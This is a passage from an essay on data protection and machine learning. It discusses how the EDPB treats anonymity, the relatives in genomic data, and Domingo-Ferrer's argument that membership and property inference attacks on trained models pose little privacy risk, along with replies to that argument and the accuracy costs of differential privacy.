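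Family data remains difficult under the EDPB's approach, which lets data count as anonymous for one recipient and personal for another, depending on what each could realistically do with it. In *It's all 'relative'*, Chatzitheodorou (2026) points out that keeping a genomic dataset away from participants' relatives doesn't stop another recipient from using the relatives' genetic information to identify a participant.

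### The argument that attacks on models are overrated

In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) criticises European rules for assuming that publishing a trained model is about as risky as publishing its training data. He argues that most attacks on models would reveal little in practice.

Domingo-Ferrer's main target is membership inference. Suppose Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil's record was in the training data, and what he earns. Domingo-Ferrer says she can be certain only if two conditions hold.

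- The data must cover the whole population. Otherwise, a record that matches what she knows about Neil may belong to someone similar.
- All the matching records must show about the same income. Otherwise, she can't tell which income is his.

Training data rarely meets the first condition, and a developer can ensure that it doesn't by training on only a sample. Domingo-Ferrer also cites a review he co-wrote, which found no membership attack that was both reliable and practical to run against an accurate model that didn't overfit. Another study he cites found that membership attacks on pre-trained language models did barely better than random guessing, though models fine-tuned on further data were far more vulnerable.

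He says the most obvious way to infer an attribute from a model is to run a membership test for each possible value. Zhao and colleagues' experiments support his doubts about that method, since their membership attacks couldn't tell a person's true record from a near copy. But the warfarin attack and the neuron attack don't use membership tests, so his two conditions don't apply to them.

Domingo-Ferrer also asks for more certainty than many attackers need. An insurer can act on an 80% chance of illness. The EDPB requires only enough accuracy and confidence for someone to distinguish a person from others and treat that person differently. Data on small groups can also come close to meeting both of Domingo-Ferrer's conditions. The town's survey does, because it covers the whole minority and nearly everyone in it gave the same answer.

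He sees little privacy risk in property inference, since a fact about a whole dataset isn't a fact about any one person in it. He makes an exception for models trained jointly on many people's devices, where one device's data may describe only its owner. In his view, only a person's own record matters, so Jayaraman and Evans would object that a property such as the link between ethnicity and diagnosis helps an attacker make guesses about individuals.

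Domingo-Ferrer concludes that defences that make models much less accurate may often be unnecessary, and says differential privacy can lower accuracy by ten percentage points or more. The loss varies widely. At ε = 1, Jayaraman and Evans's hospital model lost 16 points and their census model lost none. Differential privacy is a poor remedy for concerns about population patterns, even when it has little effect on accuracy.
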